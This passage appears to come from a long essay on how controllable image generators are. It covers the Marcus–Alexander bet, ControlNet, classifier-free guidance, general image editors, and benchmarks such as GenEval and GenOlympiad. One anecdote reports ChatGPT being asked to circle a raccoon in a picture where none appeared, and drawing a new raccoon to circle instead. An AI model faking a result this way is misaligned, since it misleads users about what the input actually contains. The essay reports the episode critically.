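The same arithmetic shows how little the bet required. The raven prompt has about seven requirements: the stained glass, the woman, the library, the raven, its place on her shoulder, the key, and the key's place in its mouth. A model that met each of them only 68% of the time would draw the whole scene correctly in about 6.7% of pictures, giving it an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the other four prompts were equally hard, it would also have an even chance of winning the bet. GPT-4o did much better than that. Together the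 five prompts contain roughly thirty requirements, so a model needs about 98% accuracy on each to have an even chance of getting them all right on the first try.

But the requirements are probably not independent. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, asked people whether pictures by DALL-E 3 matched the prompts. For simple relations such as "on", "in" and "near", average agreement was above 80%, compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2. Agreement fell significantly when the researchers swapped the roles, so that a rabbit chased a tiger, although the animals and the relation were the same. It was also fairly low for most prompts that combined two relations.

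Fu and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 3 had seen fewer scenes like the reversed ones in training. Their evidence is thin. They used a text model to estimate how likely each prompt was, and the correlation with agreement was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Still, the drop itself favours Marcus. If a model can draw a rabbit, a tiger and a chase but struggles to make the rabbit do the chasing, the length of the description is not the problem.

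### Tests after the bet

Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, measured progress on a different set of requests. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist who has often discussed such failures with Marcus. In July 2025 he repeated 17 requests he had made to ChatGPT in November 2024, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. ChatGPT had three attempts at each, and Davis described what was wrong after each failure. It failed 11 requests in November but only four in July, when its mistakes were mostly much smaller.

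He also added one new request, for a bicycle with both pedals visible, and ChatGPT failed it. Three of the five failures in July involved bicycles. When Davis asked for a bicycle without wheels, ChatGPT could not draw an unbroken chain, and he said it apparently did not know that a bicycle chain forms a loop. The old requests had been online since 2022, so Marcus's worry about leaked prompts applies to them too. One new request is too few to tell whether leaks affected the results.

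OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. The next day, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examined a labelled picture of a bicycle that another user had made with it. A brake was labelled as part of the frame, a gear was labelled as a brake, and one label pointed at empty space. Marcus then tried a new request, for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers. In the result, the rear gear mechanism was stuck in the back wheel and a handlebar was shaped like a saddle. He admitted that the average person could not draw this correctly either.

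Keleher asks every new image generator for a spider without its left front leg (*ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*). All the earlier ones failed. Images 2.0 came closest, but it removed the wrong leg, and attempts to correct this produced a spider with five legs.

Willison (2026), in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, asked Images 2.0 for a crowded scene with a raccoon holding a ham radio hidden in it. He could not find a raccoon in the picture made at the default settings. The same model included one at high quality and what he believed was the maximum resolution, which cost about 40 cents. One picture at each setting is weak evidence, but some failures may depend on how much computation goes into a picture as well as on what the model learned in training. Another user then asked ChatGPT to circle the raccoon in one of the pictures where Willison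 had found none, and it drew a new raccoon and circled that. Alexander's idea of drawing in stages and checking each one will not work if the model doing the checking adds the object it was asked to find.

Yet Images 2.0 could handle combinations that earlier models could not. A few days later, Willison (2026) shared a picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. In *Image generation* (2025), Marcus recalled that he had titled a 2022 essay "Horse rides astronaut" because he thought unusual phrases like this one required more than statistical matching.

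There is less evidence about ChatGPT Images 2.5, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* that it follows instructions better over several turns. In his one test, it added a raccoon scientist to an existing chart, a much easier task than Marcus's tandem.

Marcus's prediction still has a year to run, and the tests of April 2026 favour him. But the failures have changed since 2022, when models put the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Many of the later errors concern how a bicycle works, and a model that combined parts well could still make them if it had learned too little about bicycles. The spider is a better example for Marcus, because the request is short and needs no special knowledge.

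### Whether scale won the bet

Alexander had predicted a larger model that was otherwise much the same. GPT-4o differed from DALL-E 2 in several other ways, some of which began with the models in between.

One was the text encoder, the part of the system that reads the prompt. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It can often find the right match just from which words appear in a caption, without tracking which object has which property. Imagen used a language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters more. DALL-E 3 also grew out of experiments with T5, an encoder of this kind.

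The training captions changed as well. Betker, Goh and colleagues, in *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), observed that people writing captions often leave out the number, position and colour of objects. They trained a model to write detailed captions and used its output for 95% of DALL-E 3's training captions. They also trained three image models that differed only in their captions. One used the original captions, one used short machine-written captions and one used long ones. On an automatic measure of how well pictures match text, both models with machine-written captions did slightly better than the first on ordinary descriptions and markedly better on detailed ones. Scale cannot explain the gain, because the models were the same size and trained on the same pictures.

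DALL-E 3 as a whole improved more. On short prompts from the DrawBench test, an AI judge considered 70.4% of its pictures correct, compared with 49.0% for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues warn in a footnote against crediting this gain to the captions alone, because DALL-E 3 was also larger and had many other improvements.

GPT-4o moved image generation inside a language model. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) describes joint training on online images and text, followed by "aggressive post-training". It says the model could handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. The announcement does not give the model's size or explain what the post-training rewarded. If the post-training rewarded pictures that matched their prompts, it was a form of dedicated control. Images 2.0 added reasoning before drawing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image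 model reasons before it draws*.

The bet is good evidence for the loose claim that general training improves control, but it did not test the strict one. Alexander's first guess, that a better language model would fix the problem, fits the history better than his prediction of a bigger DALL-E. Marcus can also argue that his position survives. He wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. Vitor's position did worst, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes before anyone had built a machine with all of a person's abilities.

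A better test of scale appeared in the same month as the bet. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, trained Google's Parti model at four sizes. Parti turns a picture into 1,024 tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model does with text. All four versions used the same mixture of training data and the same image tokeniser. For every prompt, each version made 16 pictures, and the same separate model picked the best match. Unlike the others, the largest version started with a pretrained text encoder, but at 3 billion parameters pretraining the encoder had lowered the training loss only marginally.

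Picture quality improved with every increase in model size. FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, fell from 14.10 at 350 million parameters to 10.71 at 750 million, 8.10 at 3 billion and 7.23 at 20 billion. FID does not test whether a picture matches its prompt, so the researchers also asked people to compare pictures from the two largest versions for about 1,600 prompts. The 20-billion-parameter version won 62.7% of the comparisons on matching the prompt, where two equally good models would each win 50%. It had a clear advantage on prompts that involved writing, unusual perspectives or imaginary scenes.

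This is evidence that scale improves control, but Parti still made many errors at 20 billion parameters. Asked for ten red apples, it drew 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6 in its eight top-ranked pictures. It usually placed objects correctly on the left or right only by chance. It often drew things the prompt excluded, such as bananas when asked for a plate without bananas. The researchers could get a horse on top of an astronaut only by avoiding the word "riding", and even then most of the pictures had errors.

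Parti could reliably draw up to seven objects of one kind, but it failed almost completely whenever a prompt gave numbers for more than one kind, such as two baseballs and three tennis balls. If its errors had been independent, it should have managed such prompts. The problem therefore seems to lie in combining requirements, and higher accuracy on each one would not necessarily fix it. The largest Parti model had 20 billion parameters, so a much larger one might still have overcome the problem.

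They also point out that an older program, WordsEye, could already do several things in 2001 that Parti could not. It analysed the grammar of a description, then selected, scaled and placed three-dimensional models to fit it. It could put a ten-foot cat exactly five feet behind a man, and could handle counting and negation. Like the cup-placing program, it got this precision from explicit rules, but it could draw a much narrower range of things than Parti. Yu and colleagues hoped that later systems would combine Parti's breadth and visual quality with that kind of control.

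## ControlNet: a network added to direct an image generator

Eight months after the Parti paper, *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, a system that offered part of that combination. ControlNet is a second network, attached to an already trained image generator, that takes in a sketch, a stick figure or a depth map and steers the image to follow it. General image editors have since begun to do the same job without an added network, so ControlNet is a good case for testing whether general training eventually makes dedicated control unnecessary.

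### What words leave out

A pose skeleton in one common format marks 17 points on the body, or 34 coordinates. A depth map gives the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel, or 262,144 values for a 512-by-512 image. The prompt "A man with his left arm raised" specifies only a few of the skeleton's coordinates, and only roughly, so someone who has a particular pose in mind tends to reword the prompt, look at the result and reword it again.

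In principle a user could write all the numbers out. In *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic alternative, a description in words. They had a vision-language model describe 5,000 edge maps, which show the outlines in a photograph as white lines on black. Then they gave Qwen-Image-Edit, a general image editor with 20 billion parameters, either a caption, the caption plus the description, or the caption plus the map itself. Software extracted the edges from the new pictures and scored them against the originals out of 100, penalising both missing and surplus edge pixels.

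The caption alone scored 6.75, the description raised this to 7.79, and the map raised it to 14.90. The description therefore improved the score by about an eighth as much as the map did. It also made the pictures match their captions less well, apparently because the long text about layout competed with the caption. The model that wrote the descriptions had only 7 billion parameters, and a better one might narrow the gap.

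### Turning up the caption

Image generators already had one general-purpose control when ControlNet appeared: classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference that the caption makes to the predicted noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, give the formula as

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z)

Here z is the noisy picture, c is the caption or class label, ε(z, c) is the prediction made with c, and ε(z) is the prediction made without it. When the guidance weight w is 0, the software uses ε(z, c) unchanged. When w is 1, it moves past ε(z, c), away from ε(z), by the full distance between the two.

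The idea comes from Bayes' rule, by which the ratio p(z | c) / p(z) is proportional to the probability that a picture z has the label c. Raising the ratio therefore favours pictures that could hardly have any other label. An earlier method needed a separate classifier trained on noisy pictures. Ho and Salimans did without one by changing one line of code in training and one in generation.

Ho and Salimans measured the effect of guidance on a model that drew 128-pixel pictures of ImageNet's object classes. The Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises the pictures confidently, rose from 82 without guidance to 158 at w = 0.3 and 421 at w = 4. FID, which is lower when the pictures are closer to real ones, improved from 7.27 to 2.43 and then worsened to 21.53. Strong guidance produces clear, typical examples with saturated colours, but less variety. Guidance also requires running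 the network twice per step. When they halved the number of steps to compensate, FID was 3.04, slightly worse than the 2.97 of a comparable model guided by a classifier.

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion all adopted the technique, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). But guidance can only amplify a condition that the network already takes as input. A higher weight makes the man's arm more obviously raised but does not set the angle of his elbow. Materzyńska (2025), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, used guidance with negative prompts to remove a named concept from pictures, but proposed a separate method for changing an attribute by degrees. *GenCtrl* found that kind of control missing in experiments that requested a percentage of colour saturation.

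### A locked model and a trainable copy

Further training on pictures paired with skeletons could teach the generator to use skeletons as an input, but a large model trained on so few examples can overfit them and lose much of what it learned before. The largest datasets for such tasks held about 100,000 examples, 1/50,000 of the number in the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

Zhang and colleagues therefore lock the original model's weights. Stable Diffusion's network has 12 encoder blocks that condense the noisy picture, a middle block, and 12 decoder blocks that build the prediction. ControlNet copies the encoder blocks and the middle block and trains only the copy. The copy receives the same noisy picture as the original, plus the control map. Its 13 outputs go into the original's middle block and the 12 connections that carry information from encoder to decoder.

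The joints between the two networks are *zero convolutions*, small layers whose weights and biases all start at zero. For a single block, the calculation is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂( F( x + Z₁(c); Θ_c ) )

F(x; Θ) is the locked block applied to its input x, Θ_c holds the copy's trainable parameters, c is the control map in numerical form, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the zero convolutions. At the start of training, Z₂ outputs zero for any input, so y is the same as in the original model. A new layer with random weights would add noise to a working model.

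A layer full of zeros can still learn, because the correction to each weight depends on the input that weight multiplies, and the features that reach Z₂ are not zero. Z₂ therefore moves away from zero at the first update, and after that the error signal passes through it to the copy and to Z₁. The system draws good pictures throughout training, but it starts following the map suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps and in one example at step 6,133.

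The training objective is still the squared error of the predicted noise, with no term for getting the pose right. But each training picture now comes with its map, so a network that follows the map predicts the noise better. Zhang and colleagues also blanked out half the captions, so the copy had to get its information from the map.

Such pairs are easy to make, because existing software can extract the edges, depth or skeleton from ordinary photographs. Training the edge version of ControlNet took 3 million pairs and 600 hours of GPU time, and training a pose version took 200,000 pairs and 300 hours.

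### From a skeleton to a picture

Suppose a user has a photograph of a dancer and wants an image of a chef in the same pose. A pose detector finds the dancer's joints and draws a coloured stick figure on a black square of 512 by 512 pixels. Four small layers shrink the drawing to a grid of 64 by 64, the size at which Stable Diffusion works internally.

Generation starts from random noise on a grid of that size and the prompt "chef in the kitchen". At every step, the locked encoder processes the noisy grid and the prompt, while the copy processes both of these and the skeleton. The copy's outputs shift the decoder's features, so an arm begins to form where the skeleton has one. The software then applies guidance and removes a little noise. It runs 20 of these steps by default, and a final decoder then turns the grid into a picture of a chef. The pose comes from the skeleton, the job and the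 room come from the prompt, and everything else, including the light and the pattern of the tiles, comes from the original model.

Guidance exaggerates the difference between a prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. If the skeleton goes into both and the user has written no prompt, the predictions are identical and guidance has no effect. If the skeleton goes only into the prediction with the prompt, guidance exaggerates the skeleton's effect too and becomes very strong. Zhang and colleagues chose the second arrangement and weighted the copy's outputs according to the resolution of each block. To control depth as well as pose, a user can run two ControlNets and add their outputs.

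### What ControlNet achieved in 2023

In one test, 12 people ranked pictures that five systems had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best rank. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for following the sketch and 4.22 for quality. Turning up the strength setting on a rival system, Sketch-Guided Diffusion, raised its average for following the sketch from 2.31 to 3.28 but lowered its average for quality from 3.21 to 2.52, the same trade-off as with guidance.

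Another test used segmentation maps, which colour each region of a scene by what it contains. ControlNet followed these maps more closely than earlier systems did, but far from exactly. When software recovered the regions from the pictures, their overlap with the correct map was 0.35 for ControlNet and 0.31 for the best earlier system, compared with 0.58 for real photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a depth version on 200,000 pictures, using one consumer graphics card for five days. They compared it with a depth-controlled model from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which had used more than 12 million pictures and thousands of GPU-hours. People who had studied 100 pictures from each model could tell the two models' pictures apart only 52% of the time. This is impressive given how much less data and computing time the ControlNet version used. The result shows that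 the pictures looked alike, but not that they followed the depth maps equally well. Both models were built for depth control, so the comparison is between two kinds of dedicated control.

The ablation experiments are more relevant to the dispute about scale. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each copied block with a single small layer, the system could no longer interpret a sketch without a full prompt. When they kept the copy but gave the layers connecting it to the original model random starting weights, performance fell to about the same level, apparently because noise early in training destroyed what the copy had retained from the original. Much of ControlNet's power therefore comes from the knowledge of bodies, rooms and objects that the original model learned from billions of pictures.

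### General editors on the same maps

By 2026 most leading image models were also editors that took pictures and plain-language instructions together. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) lists more than twenty, including GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 Max. They differ in what they accept besides words. The technical report on *Seedream 4.0* (2025) already listed generation from visual signals as a feature, while in April 2026 *PhyEdit* (2026) still classed GPT-Image-1.5, Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro and Nano Banana Pro as systems that accept no explicit spatial handles. But even the makers of general models seem to have decided that words are not enough. ChatGPT Images 2.5, released that September, lets users draw a sketch or mark the place they want changed. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, a woman designing a tattoo circled the part she wanted redrawn.

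The best measured comparison with dedicated networks comes from Yang and colleagues. They gave three open image editors control maps as ordinary pictures, with an instruction to turn each map into a photograph. They added no components and did no training. The table compares their results for Qwen-Image-Edit with published scores for ControlNet and ControlNet++, a 2024 successor that is also trained with feedback on how well each picture matches its map.

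| Control map | Measure | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | error (lower is better) | 35.90 | 28.32 | 33.83 |
| Segmentation | overlap, % | 32.55 | 43.64 | 46.24 |
| Pose | precision, % | 69.19 | – | 65.97 |
| Edges | edge match, % | 34.65 | 37.04 | 14.90 |

On depth, Qwen-Image-Edit beat the original ControlNet but lost to ControlNet's successor. On segmentation, it and the other two editors, FireRed and LongCat, beat both. Plain Stable Diffusion already scores 55.71 on pose, so the raw pose scores make the differences look smaller than they are. Measured from that baseline, Qwen-Image-Edit achieved 76% of ControlNet's improvement and FireRed achieved 92%. LongCat, the smallest of the three editors at 6 billion parameters, showed no improvement.

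The editor did clearly worse than ControlNet on edges. The measure is strict, since a line slightly out of place can count as both a missing edge and an extra one. The set-up may also have lowered the editor's score. Its edge pictures, made at 512 pixels, had an FID of 58, compared with 19 for its depth pictures, which were made at 1,024 pixels from the same collection. Even so, the editor's score of 14.90 is less than half of ControlNet's.

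These comparisons are unfair to both sides. For the segmentation test, Yang and colleagues had a vision-language model write new captions, because they had found that richer captions made the editors follow the maps better. The older systems' scores come from earlier papers that didn't use these captions. But the control networks were attached to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model with roughly a billion parameters. Even with 20 billion parameters and three years of general progress, an editor beat ControlNet on depth but not ControlNet++. A ControlNet attached to a model as strong as Qwen-Image-Edit might well have won on every row.

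Tests run by the makers of dedicated methods favour those methods more strongly, as one would expect. *Canvas-to-Image* (2025) trained a model on canvases containing skeletons and labelled boxes, and reports that it placed people more accurately than Qwen-Image-Edit and Google's Nano Banana. The paper suggests that a gap in Nano Banana's training may explain some of its errors. *CannyEdit* (2025), which uses edge control to protect the rest of a picture during an edit, reports that users can set the place and size of a change with a mask. Instruction-based editors could not match this, even when given the mask in several ways.

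### Where dedicated control went next

Researchers have kept improving ControlNet. *CPO* (2025) has ControlNet generate an image, extracts the pose from that image, and uses this slightly wrong pose as the rejected option in preference training. *PoseDreamer* (2026) applies related training to a model controlled by three-dimensional body poses, and raises the similarity between requested and generated joints from 0.874 to 0.927. *Improving Controllable Generation* (2026) aims to make such networks learn faster.

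Other methods add controls that ControlNet's maps cannot express. A flat box shows where a car should be but not which way it faces. *SceneDesigner++* (2026) lets the user set an object's position, size and rotation in three dimensions. Its rotation error on still pictures was 0.24, compared with 1.73 for control by flat boxes and 1.10 for three-dimensional boxes. The paper compared it only with other dedicated methods, so it is unclear how well a current general editor would do the same task.

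*Controlla* (Murthy, Karimi Monsefi and Ramnath, 2026) addresses the problem of changing the emotion on a face while keeping the person recognisable, a task for which there is no map. The system takes a picture, a reference photograph, a text and a sound clip, and condenses them into two lists of numbers, one for identity and one for emotion. A locked Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates the face from both lists. To change the expression, the user changes the emotion list and leaves the identity list unchanged.

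Training arranges the emotion list to match a graph in which similar emotions are neighbours. The main term it minimises is

Σ |D_e(i, j) − D_z(k, l)|² · π_ik · π_jl

D_e is the distance between two emotions on the graph, D_z is the distance between two faces in the system's internal numbers, and π records which face goes with which emotion. If the term is small, emotions that are close on the graph have faces that are close inside the model. Another term pushes the two lists to vary independently, so that adding a smile does not change the person's identity.

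Murthy and colleagues tested the systems on pictures from AffectNet, a collection of faces labelled by emotion. Controlla produced the right emotion 72.8% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the general editor FLUX.1 Kontext, 60.3% for ControlNet++, and 69.2% for ControlNet++ combined with a method for learning a particular face. The general editor did better than ControlNet++ alone, which is not surprising, since a spatial map carries little information about mood. Controlla's lead is modest, and some of its training pictures also came from AffectNet, although Murthy and colleagues checked for near-duplicates.

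The graph seems to help. On the main benchmark, accuracy was 76.4% with the graph, 74.3% without it and 73.7% with a random graph. But model size helped too. In a separate comparison, the larger generator SDXL scored 75.2% with no added control, while Controlla scored 77.6% on its much smaller base.

Controlla also comes with a theorem about control, which says less than it may seem to. It defines a model as controllable if the difference between two pictures is at most a constant times the distance between the two emotions, plus an error:

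‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L·D_e(u, v) + δ

The theorem shows that the definition holds on average if the training terms are small and the generator responds smoothly. The definition limits how much a picture may change but sets no minimum. A model that drew the same neutral face for every emotion would satisfy it perfectly, even though in *GenCtrl*'s terms the model could reach only one output. Evidence that users get what they ask for therefore has to come from the accuracy scores.

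### Whose data taught the editors?

On one reading of this history, models eventually learn through general training to do what each control method did, which fits the pattern Sutton described. In 2023, a user needed separate ControlNets for edges, depth and poses. Each was a copy of a particular model's blocks, so a new base model required a new set. The examples in *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), a paper on a popular program for connecting image models, still include separate ControlNet files for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A single editing model now handles all three kinds of map, some of them better than the specialised networks did.

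The editors may instead have learned this from the same sort of paired data that ControlNet and its successors used. Yang and colleagues concede that the editors' web-scale training data may have contained depth maps and segmentation masks, though probably as a very small share. The editors' behaviour also suggests this. When asked to repaint a photograph as a depth map, Qwen-Image-Edit scored 0.938 on a standard accuracy measure for indoor scenes, close to a specialist model's 0.952. FireRed could paint maps that use colour to show which way each surface faces, with an average error of about 17 degrees, within the range of specialist models. A model would probably need to have seen examples to produce that colour code.

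The pose results are the best evidence against this reading. FireRed was bad at drawing skeletons from photographs. Even after correction for position and scale, it put only 24% of joints in the right place, compared with 89% for a specialist. Yet it followed the skeletons it was given almost as well as ControlNet did. If it had trained on many pairs of skeletons and photographs, it would probably have done better in both directions. Stick figures are common enough online that a model might learn what they mean without a special dataset.

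Deliberate training on pairs still appears to make a large difference. Vision Banana is a proprietary image generator that had extra training on tasks such as segmentation. According to figures that Yang and colleagues cite, it reached an overlap of 69.9% when segmenting street scenes, while Qwen-Image-Edit reached 24.3% without such training. The two started from different base models, so the training may explain only part of the gap. But Yang and colleagues plan to train their own system in the same way, by mixing depth maps, masks and similar pictures into the editors' training.

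If developers do that on purpose, they no longer need a separate network, but they still provide dedicated control through a training stage. If the pairs were already on the web, the control comes from general training. Neither case supports the strict claim that scale alone brings control, unless the maps were in the training data all along and the models only needed to be larger. The three editors provide little evidence of that. LongCat, with 6 billion parameters, did slightly better than the 20-billion-parameter Qwen-Image-Edit on one of the two segmentation benchmarks and much worse on poses, but the two also differed in design and data, so size may have had little to do with either result.

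## Exact constraints: image models compared with models that write code

Some requests leave most of the picture open but require one fact to be exact. A user who wants 23 dice that add up to 131 may not care where the dice lie, so a sketch or a depth map is little help. But if one die is wrong, the image fails the request. Requests like this now make up one of the hardest tests of image generators, which already do well on easier tests.

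### How GenEval wore out

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) was the standard test for about three years. It has 553 short prompts built from templates, such as "a photo of three cups". The prompts test single objects, pairs of objects, counts from two to four, colours, positions, and pairs of objects with different colours. An object detector finds the objects in each picture, simple rules check their number and position, and CLIP identifies their colours. A picture passes only if everything matches. In 2023 these scores matched human judgements 83% of the time, almost as often as the judges agreed with each other (88%). The best model, IF-XL, got 61% of its pictures right.

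Ghosh and colleagues also compared three sizes of IF that shared one text encoder, which makes this one of the cleaner tests of scale alone. The overall score rose with size from 52% to 54% and then 61%. Counting improved from 53% to 66%, and giving two objects different colours improved from 14% to 35%. Position rose from 10% to 15%, then fell to 13%. Longer training did little for Stable Diffusion 1, whose five successive versions all scored between 41% and 44%. Stable Diffusion 2, which has a different text encoder, reached 51%.

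*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that recent models score about 90% on the test, but by then the automatic scorer had become unreliable. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge pictures by eight models. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the scorer gave 44.8% and the people 42.5%, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the first of Google's Nano Banana models, the scorer gave 75.4% and the people 93.1%. When Gemini received more detailed versions of the prompts, the human score reached 96.7%, which left almost no room for improvement on the test.

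The pictures had changed while the scorer stayed the same, a problem Kamath and colleagues call *benchmark drift*. The detector had learned from photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it mistook one newer model's table for a bench. The gains claimed for new models were often 2 or 3 points on GenEval, much less than the scorer's error. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way to improve pictures during generation, used GPT-5.5 to review 227 pictures made with its method that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 passed 190.

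A better automatic scorer is hard to build. *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 500 pictures. The correlation with the human ratings was −0.03 for GenEval and only 0.22 for SANEval's own scorer.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten parts (objects, attributes, counts or relations). One prompt describes purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind metal croissants, with exact numbers of flamingos and croissants. Human judges found that the best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of the parts right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If every part had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, the model would get about 38% of whole prompts right, so most of its failures seem to come from independent errors on individual parts. But the four leading models got almost none of the longest prompts right,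 while the same calculation gives about 12%.

### Grading 23 dice

GenOlympiad, released in October 2026, has 801 prompts that average 199 words and cover nine abilities, from counting and readable text to perspective and following the laws of physics. Claude Opus 5 proposed about 1,600 tasks, and five image models attempted them. Hu and colleagues mostly kept tasks on which the five models scored low on average but at least two scored above zero.

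Each task has its own grading program, with easy questions about whether the picture shows the right sort of thing and an average of 2.2 hard questions about the exact requirements. For the dice task, the program first uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model, to check whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are clearly visible. If either check fails, the picture scores zero.

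The hard questions are whether there are 23 dice and whether their numbers add up to 131. Vision-language models often get such questions wrong when asked directly, so the program breaks them into smaller steps. Gemini locates the dice, the program draws a box around each one, and Gemini checks whether the box really contains a die. If it doesn't, the program and Gemini try again, up to a set number of times. Gemini then reads the number on each die, and the program stores it with the box's size and position. A short Python script, not Gemini, counts the dice and adds up the numbers. The instructions for writing these programs forbid telling Gemini how many dice to expect.

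Suppose a picture shows 23 dice with a total of 80. The count is correct but the sum is wrong, so the picture's strict score is 0 and its relaxed score is the weight the program gives to the count. A model's overall strict score is the percentage of graded tasks on which it passes every hard question.

A total of 80 would be typical, since 23 dice average 80.5. The prompt requires 131, only seven below the maximum of 138, so at least 16 of the dice must show a six. An image of a typical roll will almost certainly fail.

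Hu and colleagues recruited 41 people to check the grader on 365 questions, and it agreed with their majority answer on 95.3% of them. On 117 hard questions that needed the drawn boxes and lines, agreement was 91.5% with the drawings and 68.4% without. The grader is slightly too strict, since in 13 of the 17 disagreements it failed something people had passed.

If Gemini cannot locate the objects in a picture, the program leaves that task out of the model's score. This happened more often with weaker models. Gemini probably failed on some of those pictures because they were bad, in which case the weaker models' scores are too high.

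### Newer models and larger models

Google's Nano Banana Pro did best among the image models, with a strict score of 23.9 out of 100 and a relaxed score of 40.0. GPT-Image-2.5, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5, scored 14.9 and 29.6. Hu and colleagues tested its Sunburst version, which Willison thinks is the stronger of the two available versions.

These scores are low partly because the tests use tasks that image models tend to fail. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested Nano Banana Pro on 48 difficult descriptions of real photographs. The model scored 84.8 out of 100, with partial credit.

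OpenAI's models have improved steadily on GenOlympiad. GPT-Image-1, the generator that won Alexander's five-prompt bet, has a strict score of 5.2, GPT-Image-1.5 scores 6.0, GPT-Image-2 scores 10.2 and GPT-Image-2.5 scores 14.9. But the benchmark's tasks were selected based on the failures of five models, including GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2, which probably lowered those two models' scores. Some of the jump from GPT-Image-2 to GPT-Image-2.5 may therefore come from the choice of tasks. Comparing GPT-Image-1 with GPT-Image-2.5 avoids most of this problem, and the score still nearly triples. This supports the loose claim that general training improves control, though OpenAI has not published enough about these models to show what caused the gain.

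Size made almost no difference within the open model families. The three Sana models, with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters, had strict scores of 1.2%, 1.4% and 1.0%. Two versions of FLUX.2 klein, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, both scored 2.9%. This is weak evidence against scale, because the gap between the best and worst Sana models is only about three of roughly 800 tasks, and the test is too hard to measure improvement when nearly every model fails it. On GenEval, a much easier test, the larger IF models scored higher.

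A test of medium difficulty would be more informative. For *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,230 prompts about the arrangement of scenes, with ten multiple-choice questions on each picture. Guessing scores about 20%. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with 2 billion parameters, scored 54.6%, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8 billion, scored 54.0%. The two models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. Across all the models they tested, Wang and colleagues report that larger ones generally do better, but they also stress the role of the text encoder.

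Fine-tuning three models on 15,400 pictures with detailed spatial descriptions raised their scores by 4.2 to 5.7 points. The training prompts followed the same design as the test, so the gain on other kinds of spatial requests may be smaller.

Abdoli and colleagues argue that exact requirements will stay comparatively hard at any scale. They reason that image generators of every current design turn text into continuous quantities and those into pixels, with nothing that represents "exactly four". Their study did not vary model size, so this is a hypothesis. Near-perfect scores from human raters on GenEval suggest that a generator can learn small counts anyway. The argument better fits GenOlympiad's quantity tasks, which involve larger numbers, exact ratios and instrument readings. Nano Banana Pro passed only 17.1% of them.

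### Drawing by writing a program

Hu and colleagues gave the same prompts to two general language models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had to write a single web page that draws the picture in a browser, with no access to photographs or other files. GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 40.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 37.5, both far above Nano Banana Pro's 23.9.

For the dice, such a program can store a list of sixteen sixes and seven fives, check that it has 23 entries and adds up to 131, and draw a square with the right dots for each entry. Another GenOlympiad prompt asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A program can put the compass at (x_c, y_c) and the sun at (x_s, y_s), and then turn the needle to the angle

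θ = atan2(y_s − y_c, x_s − x_c)

Here atan2 is a standard function that returns the direction from one point to another, so the needle will point at the sun wherever the program puts the sun. An image model has no such calculation and has to align the needle with the sun as it forms the picture.

Even so, GPT-6 Astra failed about 60% of the tasks. It passed only 25.6% of those on physical consistency and 26.7% of those on spatial reasoning. Code ensures that the picture matches the program, but the program can misrepresent the world, for example with a mistaken rule for shadows. The language models also had only one attempt, with no view of the result.

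The comparison favours the code-writing models in other ways. They could search the web for facts, and their instructions told them to calculate every quantity in code because someone could check it afterwards. The image models received only the task. The selection process also removed many tasks that image models could do, but none for being easy to program.

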